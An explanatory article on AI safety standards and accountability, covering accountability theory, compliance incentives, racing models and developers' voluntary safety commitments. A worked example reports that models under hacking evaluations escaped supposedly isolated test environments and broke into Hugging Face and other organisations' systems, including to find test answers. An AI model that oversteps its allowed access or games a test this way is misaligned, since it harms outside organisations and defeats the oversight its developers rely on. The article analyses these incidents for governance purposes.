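# Safety standards for AI and the accountability that binds them

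## Safety standards, accountability and the claim that each needs the other

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated requirement for an AI system, or for the way an organisation builds and runs one. A legislature, a technical committee or the company that sells the system may write the standard, and it need not be law. Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. According to a widespread view in AI governance, standards and accountability need each other, because a standard that nobody has to answer for remains an aspiration, and holding a company to account without clear criteria is arbitrary.

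The view matters in practice because AI developers write many of the criteria that others use to judge them. In published safety frameworks, the leading developers name the severe risks they test for and say what they will do at given thresholds. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that this leaves "the party whose conduct is in question" to decide which risks are tolerable. Singhal contrasts this practice with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guideline that defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under the guideline, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. If that definition is right, a developer cannot decide alone whether its model is safe, however good its tests are.

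### What a standard can ask for

Standards ask for different things, and the difference affects how easily an outsider can catch a breach.

Some safety standards specify a result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote one in August 2026 for the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that a test of a model's hacking ability should by default run in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Anyone who sees the model reach the internet from that environment can tell that the tester has not met the standard. But people may discover the breach only after the model has reached the internet.

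Other standards prescribe a step. The same Anthropic practices, for example, require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Compliance is easy to check from a log, but a model can still end up on the open internet even when the tester carries out the verification faithfully.

A standard for managing risk largely leaves the organisation to decide what result to aim for and what steps to take. For instance, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers (the EU's word for developers) of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty can cover dangers that legislators did not think to list. But it does not specify how much risk may remain, and a developer that assessed its risks badly can still say that it carried out an assessment.

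A standard's criterion is the part specific enough that an outsider could tell if it was not met. "No internet access" is already a criterion, but "mitigate systemic risks" needs more detail to become one.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents entered in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to do the accounting instead. Bovens complains that the term has become a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposes a narrow definition that allows an observer to establish whether accountability exists in a given case.

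Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge it. If the judgement is adverse, the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor must give its explanation to that particular forum and feel obliged to do so. An organisation that is free to choose what account it publishes, and when, does not meet the definition.

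Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences or only that an actor report and debate. Bovens includes consequences in his definition. He argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". He speaks of consequences rather than sanctions because some effective forums cannot punish. An ombudsman often has no power to sanction yet secures redress, and a national audit office exposes waste that parliament then acts on. Bovens also counts bad publicity, which may be too broad for AI companies, because almost any embarrassing week in the press would then satisfy this last element of the definition, whereas the duty to explain is harder to fake.

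Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and takes a stricter view: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun's model is the Magna Carta of 1215. Clause 61 had the barons elect twenty-five of their number, allowed any four of them to bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and backed the claim with military force. Kun's list of forums for AI includes managers who review developers' work, voters, groups that commission audits, and government regulators. Kun often treats the AI itself as the actor. Singhal's view that only people and institutions can answer for harm a model causes is more useful here.

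Responsibility and liability are easy to confuse with accountability. As Bovens notes, several languages, including French, German and Spanish, have no separate word for accountability, which makes international discussion harder. Responsibility concerns the duties someone has or the outcomes they caused, and a developer can be responsible for a harm that no one is in a position to ask about. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. It can form part of accountability when a court hears the case and questions the defendant, but a company may also settle a claim without explaining anything. A company can also be accountable for skipping a test even if nobody was harmed.

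Transparency causes the most confusion, because developers publish a great deal. Open information gives a forum material to examine, but it does not create the forum. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that the literature repeatedly conflates these terms. They call transparency alone "publication without consequence" and liability alone "punishment without proof".

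Accountability also works after the fact, which distinguishes it from other forms of control. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, illustrate this with the United States Constitution, in which a presidential veto stops an act beforehand, while impeachment applies to past conduct. But an actor who expects a hard judgement may change course in advance. If accountability makes safety standards bind, it must do so mainly through this anticipation, since judging a catastrophe afterwards cannot prevent it.

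### Two claims, either of which could be true alone

The view that standards and accountability need each other contains two separate claims. The aspiration claim is that a standard remains an aspiration if nobody can hold a developer to it. The arbitrariness claim is that a forum's judgements are arbitrary if it has no criteria.

The aspiration claim is a prediction about behaviour, and it would be false if developers met standards for reasons of their own. Kun mentions makers of network equipment, who submit their products to compatibility tests because customers will not buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. If AI safety were like that, developers would meet standards without any forum, but a regulator who fined them without criteria could still be acting arbitrarily. The arbitrariness claim could also be false while the aspiration claim was true, if a forum of experienced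 engineers judged each case soundly without written rules but developers ignored every standard that no forum enforced.

Neither claim implies that joining the two is enough. A forum can enforce a poor standard to the letter.

"Arbitrary" here means that a developer could not have known beforehand what would count as failure, and that two forums might judge the same conduct differently. How substantive the claim is depends on the definition of accountability. Grant and Keohane define it as the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge them by those standards and impose sanctions. By that definition, a penalty that rests on no accepted standard is a mere exercise of power, so the arbitrariness claim is true almost by definition. Bovens's conditions do not mention standards, so under them the claim is substantive. A forum could question, judge and punish without any criterion, and one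 can ask how bad the results would be.

Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because courts apply detailed legal standards. In a lecture on government accountability, Kettl (2008) argued conversely that as American agencies drift from the rule of law, the standards become fuzzier and the enforcement more arbitrary.

Elections are a large exception. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, writes of the "arbitrary political accountability" of governments to the people and considers its role in electoral democracies important. Voters don't have to give reasons for removing a government, and few supporters of democracy would want to change that. Arbitrary accountability can therefore have value, but it suits an electorate much better than it would suit a regulator with the power to fine one company and spare its competitor.

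Criteria also help establish what a dispute is about. Mashaw observes in *Accountability and Institutional Design* that much of the argument over accountability concerns what an institution is supposed to do rather than how accountable it is for doing it. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and with it California law, when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and considered the relevant wording ambiguous. Even a stronger forum would have had to decide what the wording required before settling the matter.

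### The four links and the governance gap

Together, the two claims suggest that a standard can govern conduct only if four things are in place: a criterion, a named party responsible for meeting it, someone able to find out whether it was met, and a consequence if it was not. A governance gap exists when there is a standard but at least one of the four is missing.

The criterion comes from the arbitrariness claim, and the other links come from Bovens's relation. Naming a responsible party is difficult in large organisations because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation, its head, every member, or each individual for his or her own part. Each solution has a drawback. For example, a forum that punishes the organisation does not have to investigate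 its inner workings, but the people who took the decision may go unpunished.

"Someone able to find out" means a person or body that has access to the facts and an interest in them, and does not want to keep them hidden. A consequence can be formal or informal, as long as the responsible party has reason to expect it.

### A worked example: the incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was behind it.

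Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had switched off the usual safeguards on several of its models to measure how well they could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. An internal alert on 19 July prompted the investigation, and staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

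OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

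How many of the four links existed on the days when the companies came forward?

Both companies had a criterion of sorts, since they intended these test environments to be closed to the internet, but the models reached the internet anyway. That criterion was each company's working rule for its own tests. California's law on the most capable models did not require OpenAI to report the incident, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained, and Mission Local reported that a state official later told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold".

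The two cases also show why the kind of standard matters. Anthropic has acknowledged that carefully checking the internet connections before the tests would have helped reveal its problem sooner. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, but the models still escaped. A standard that required only a check would have caught Anthropic's failure, but OpenAI's environment would have passed.

It was clear which companies were responsible, but less clear which teams or partners were. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment built by a partner, Irregular, and Anthropic attributed the open connection, which neither firm knew about, to a misunderstanding between them. It then chose to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which implies that its rules were not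 clear enough before the incident.

Outsiders were weakest at finding out what had happened. Hugging Face could see that something had broken in, but the public learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI announced it. In the Anthropic cases, the organisations that the company reached did not know there was anything to ask about. KQED noted that no mandatory public disclosure regime was in force. Fortune (2026) reported in July that executives at other AI companies demanded details from OpenAI, and that journalists questioned its president, Greg Brockman, who would not answer while the company was still investigating. Bovens's forum can also ask questions, but the actor has a duty to answer them.

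OpenAI did let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine how its models had behaved. They had access for 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and at OpenAI's request they agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and remedied the failure, according to Mission Local. The reviewers could therefore study the models' behaviour, but much of the company's own conduct was off limits, even though only the company could be held accountable. Anthropic later gave METR wider access, including to employees, whom it permitted to share confidential information, but this access also depended on an agreement that the company was free to refuse.

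The companies faced no prospect of a formal penalty when they published. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review, and both companies voluntarily tightened their controls. Later, California's attorney general announced an investigation, members of Congress demanded records with little success, and the European Commission, whose enforcement powers began only on 2 August, was preparing formal proceedings by December, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

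A company's voluntary account also has limits as evidence, even when the company is candid. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing in the simulation, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident, and staff came across the records while assembling material for an outside reader, METR.

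None of this proves the aspiration claim. Both companies disclosed more than the law then required. OpenAI faced a public report and a complaint to the police, so its disclosure is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence against the claim, because the company searched for breaches that the victims had not noticed and published them within a week of finding them. But these examples come only from companies that looked for failures and disclosed them. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures, and KQED rightly cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to report. Meta has since published incidents, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

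## Why a company would follow a standard that nobody enforces

The claim that an unenforced standard is only an aspiration rests on an argument about incentives. Following a safety standard usually takes a developer time, or computing power that it could have sold to customers. If a developer cares only about profit and loses nothing by breaking the standard, it has a reason to break it and no reason to follow it.

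### The compliance calculation

A simple model treats compliance as a comparison of costs. The developer complies when

C < d × e × F + L

C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that somebody detects a breach, e is the chance that an authority then acts on it, and F is the penalty. L is everything else the company expects to lose through a breach, such as customers or staff.

Suppose, for illustration, that a standard requires another round of tests before a release, and the delay would cost the developer $50 million. If half of all breaches are detected and the authority punishes 40% of those, one breach in five ends in a penalty. With penalties capped by law at $1 million, a developer that skips the tests can expect to lose at most $200,000. Even if punishment were certain, the penalty would be at most a fiftieth of the cost of the delay. Almost all of the developer's reason to comply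 would therefore have to come from L.

If the penalty is instead 3% of annual turnover, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would face a fine of $600 million. At the same odds, its expected loss would be $120 million, more than twice the cost of the delay. But a developer with a quarter of that turnover would expect to lose only $30 million and would skip the tests. The larger developer would also skip them if the chance of detection fell from 50% to 20%, because its expected loss would then be $48 million. Many of the losses in L also depend on detection, since customers will not leave over a breach they never hear about.

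The model leaves out that managers have to guess the odds, that an authority may impose less than the maximum penalty, and that some directors would run the tests whatever they cost. It also treats the cost of complying as fixed, but much of the $50 million may be business lost to a rival during the delay. Each developer would lose less if they all waited.

### Two companies in one market

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test fully or cut their testing. The table shows illustrative yearly profits in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents.

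| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 130 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 130, B 50 | A 70, B 70 |

If B tests fully, A earns 130 by cutting back on testing and 100 by testing fully. If B cuts back, A earns 70 by doing the same and 50 by testing fully. A earns more by cutting back in both cases, and so does B, so each ends up with 70 although both would earn 100 if they both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI developers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how the dilemma begins when a company spends less on safety. This improves the company's expected place in the race and worsens its competitors', which gives them a reason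 to cut as well.

A promise to test fully doesn't change what each company would earn, but an enforced rule does. If each company expects to lose 40 for cutting testing, a company that cuts testing alone earns 90 instead of 130, so both companies test. Neither pays the penalty, and each earns 30 more than it would without the rule. The rule has to bind both companies, because if only A faces the penalty, A tests and earns 50 while B cuts testing and earns 130.

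A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act alone. Anthropic's chief executive took roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but argued that common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress need the other companies too, and that some forms of coordination need government support.

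In a model by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company that holds back alone reduces the danger, but by much less than a common rule would. Gan modelled three competing developers, each of which bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race. This figure is a scenario, not an estimate, so only the comparisons matter. If a common rule holds all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the chance falls to 6%. If one company adopts that pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way and the chance falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the common rule achieves.

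In Gan's model, requiring every developer to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to about 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common pace, the risk falls to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement without penalties or speed limits, to leave the race as fast as before.

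Restraint can sometimes sustain itself, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A firm that breaks away alone therefore gains at the rate (1 − g)α, but two firms that race together each gain only (1 − g)(α − β). The firms race if the disaster risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only restraint can last if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Between these values, either outcome can last, and each firm may hold back because it expects the other to race if it breaks away.

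Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that at high risk, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, so the dilemma can become a problem of trust. But a developer that can hide its internal models for long enough can build a lead before its rival responds, which is enough to destroy this restraint in the middle range of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. So even if no authority punishes violations, someone must be able to detect them. The result also covers only disasters that ruin the developers themselves, which excludes cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, after which OpenAI stayed in business.

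There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited online participants to play competing companies in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of losing everything after winning or tying the race. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%, which fits poorly with the compliance calculation.

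In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. They found this pattern only in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. Their game also wasn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players earned 2 units each per round, while two safe players earned 1 each. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's risks than that competition traps rivals in an outcome neither wants.

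### Compatibility standards, which need no enforcer

Companies follow many technical standards without any threat of punishment. Kun's WiFi example is one case, and HTML, the standard format for web pages, is another. A browser that reads HTML differently from other browsers displays broken pages, and its users switch. A company that departs from such a standard is harmed at once, without any inspector having to detect the departure, because its product fails. In the compliance calculation, L is large even when d, e and F are all zero.

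Most safety standards lack this property. A model released without a test for dangerous capabilities works just as well for its customers as one that passed, and it reaches them sooner. If harm follows, it may come much later and fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Even when a catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else, Gan's developers count only their own share of the danger.

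Some standards need enforcement only in part. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a format for recording where an image came from and how people have altered it. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, reports that Google joined the group and that the BBC used the format. Anyone who wants others to be able to read such a label has good reason to use the common format, so the format needs no enforcer. But an image generator still works if it attaches no label, and forgers would prefer one that doesn't, so a duty to label images probably does need an enforcer.

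Standards for security against theft are closer to compatibility standards, since a developer that guards its models protects its own property. The developer's interests still diverge from the public's when a theft would harm the public more than the developer.

### Reputation, contracts, procurement and staff

For standards that don't enforce themselves, L has to come from other people. Developers emphasize reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because it attracts people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is not neutral, since this mechanism is part of his case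 for founding Anthropic. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Gupta describes a case that can be checked without taking a developer's word. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that several image generators produced fake election pictures despite their makers' policies. Midjourney performed worst. The Associated Press found that within days it was blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Anyone with an account could run that test, and any reader could understand the result. An outsider would find it much harder to learn that a developer had cut short its tests of an unreleased model. Companies also choose much of what they disclose. Meta described the training data for its first LLaMA model but, when Gupta wrote, had not done so for the second.

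A public claim about safety can also carry legal risk. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI for unsubstantiated claims about AI. Such enforcement makes false promises riskier, but it gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep promises vague.

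Customers can write a standard into a contract and enforce it in court. This puts strong pressure on the seller when the customer is large and would itself suffer from a failure, as a hospital would if a diagnostic system misread its scans. Contracts protect outsiders much less. A bank that buys a coding model has little reason to pay for tests of whether it could help a stranger build a weapon, and ordinary users mostly accept the seller's terms.

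Governments are such large customers that a safety condition in public procurement can change a whole market. But a government may want fewer limits, and then a company can suffer for keeping its own while its rivals stand to gain. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

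Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's pressure. Unlike customers and journalists, staff can see a breach from the inside, and developers compete hard to hire them. Their pressure is strongest when many of them would leave and have a more careful employer to go to. It is weak when only a small team knows about the breach, or when every employer behaves alike.

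In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement about slowing AI development if that became necessary. They asked the US government to help build the tools for it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These people have a lot of influence over their employers, but they still turned to Washington. This is consistent with the two-company table, in which no employer can solve the problem alone.

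### The case for private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the most developed case for relying on standards that the state does not impose. Companies, academics and civil society groups negotiate these specifications in an open standards body, and each company then chooses whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo do not call this ideal, but they conclude that standards bodies would govern AI better than regulators, given the faults of both.

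Regulators know less about AI than the industry does collectively, and they cannot match its salaries, which can reach $800,000 for new AI PhDs. A government that writes technical specifications into law may therefore choose bad ones, which companies must follow until the law changes. The American government's "Clipper Chip", a scheme to give police access to encrypted communications, found few users and failed within a few years, largely because a researcher had exposed its security flaws. Regulators could instead set targets and let companies choose how to meet them, as they do for air pollution. But the risks of AI are hard to measure simply, and small companies in particular may not know how to meet a general goal.

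Private standards can supply the missing detail, and companies can drop the ones that fail. The bodies that write them also face competition. In the mid-1990s, the web pioneer Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of the Internet Engineering Task Force's slow pace and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which went on to standardise the web.

Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, may cost a company money without any immediate return, but they give three reasons why it might adopt them anyway. First, legislators may impose harsher rules if private efforts look inadequate. Second, careless developers can already be held liable under negligence and product liability law, and following an accepted standard gives a company some evidence that it acted reasonably. Third, a company that abandons an open standards body for a more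 lenient one risks a public backlash, which could itself lead to regulation. The government would remain as a backstop, for example by punishing companies that falsely claim to follow a standard.

This argument is strong on who should write standards but weaker on why companies would obey them. Two of the three reasons are indirect forms of enforcement, and the backlash matters partly because it could lead to regulation. The threat of a new law also gives any single company little reason to comply, because the law would bind the whole industry. As in the two-company problem, each company does best if it cuts corners while its competitors behave well enough to keep legislators away.

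The threat of regulation must also be credible. Mueller and Yoo think the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies strengthens the case for private standards, because these cost the state less. But that hostility also makes agencies less likely to step in when private standards fail.

The administration did intervene, though hardly in the way Mueller and Yoo had in mind. BBB National Programs describes an executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Within days, on 12 June 2026, the government imposed export controls over concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a secret licensing regime without authority from Congress. If that is even partly right, a developer's cooperation with "voluntary"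 review is poor evidence that companies follow standards nobody enforces.

Amodei likened the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but they also have a federal regulator. Both examples are compatible with Mueller and Yoo's preference for private drafting, since a regulator can punish breaches of a standard it did not write. Without such a regulator, a private standard depends on customers, staff and public opinion. Developers have an uneven record of keeping their own pledges, which is a reason for caution about relying on those influences alone.

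## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies and how far they were kept

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly made safety promises to governments without agreeing to any penalty for breaking them. The compliance calculation implies that companies are unlikely to keep such promises, because the penalty is zero. Their record allows a rough check of that prediction, though outsiders can see only part of what the companies did.

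### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can copy it. The other commitments covered sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-made sound and images, public reporting, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

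In July the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models without having to test them. In September the scope widened to include any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set out all eight commitments in three pages and created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

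### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on every item. To earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company needed documents that identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

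Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. This supports the arbitrariness claim, because a regulator would have had trouble explaining fines based on verdicts that two careful people, working from the same text, did not consistently agree on.

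The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four items. Average scores also differed widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
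| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The labelling score overstates the companies' performance. Eight of them made no sound or image models and so had nothing to label, but each received all four points. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%. Every company also earned a point for joining a forum where developers can share information, just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

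The figure for model weight security is uncertain for a different reason. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, because Palantir receives zero in their text and full marks in their detailed table. Security is the weakest commitment with either average, and at least ten companies scored zero on it.

### What the scores leave out

The study measures what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. But the companies had promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could therefore guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason to stay silent, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief.

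The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So an average of 53% does not mean that companies kept 53% of their promises.

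It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments, in which case a high score may reflect only what a company was doing before it signed.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a list of capabilities also advertises the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk on the White House list. According to the study's text, only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak a model.

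This is roughly the pattern the compliance calculation predicts, with good results where compliance helps to sell the product and poor ones where it mostly protects other people. Secrecy could explain some of the low scores, but it does not easily explain the one for rewarding people who report flaws, on which eight companies scored zero. A company has good reason to publicise such a reward, because outsiders who have never heard of it won't send in reports.

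No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. This fits the calculation less well, because such help should be cheap and good for a company's image. The reason may be the commitment's vague wording more than its cost.

The companies' own reports did not settle whether they had kept their commitments. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave the point for information sharing only when a company shared more than it had disclosed publicly. Salesforce counted a reward scheme that did not specify whether it covered AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that matched each of its commitments to what it had done, but the company still chose what to list.

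Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights better. Finally, they want companies to publish proof, for instance in a report six months after signing. The first recommendation would supply a criterion and the last would help someone find out whether the company had met it, but none of the three would supply a consequence for failing to do so.

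### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were more international than those of the White House commitments, and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, as well as most of the large American developers.

The Seoul text came closer to setting a criterion. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold, though the companies set the thresholds themselves.

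In March 2025 the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. Most signatories therefore kept their promise to publish a framework, or were only slightly late. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to assess, because it requires nothing of the company until it has such a model.

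### Rewriting a framework: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can also avoid breaking its safety framework by changing it. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Other developers later adopted similar documents.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards that each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to hold back the model and, if necessary, pause training. From 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival reached the same level without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

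Anthropic's commitment affected at least one release. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft and against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold that called for them, but said it could not rule this out. No law then required the safeguards, so the release is some evidence against the claim that such commitments are only aspirations.

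In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, and commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

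Anthropic's firm commitments are now mainly about disclosure. It has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review it. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them.

Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the new version. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Capability thresholds were also blurrier than the company had expected, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable states, were probably more than any single company could achieve.

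The first reason, the two-company problem from the previous section, is a serious one, but it also shows how little the public gains from a unilateral promise. The original promise mattered most if Anthropic's rivals kept going, and Anthropic withdrew it because they did. Blurry thresholds are also a real difficulty, although they could equally have justified a more cautious threshold.

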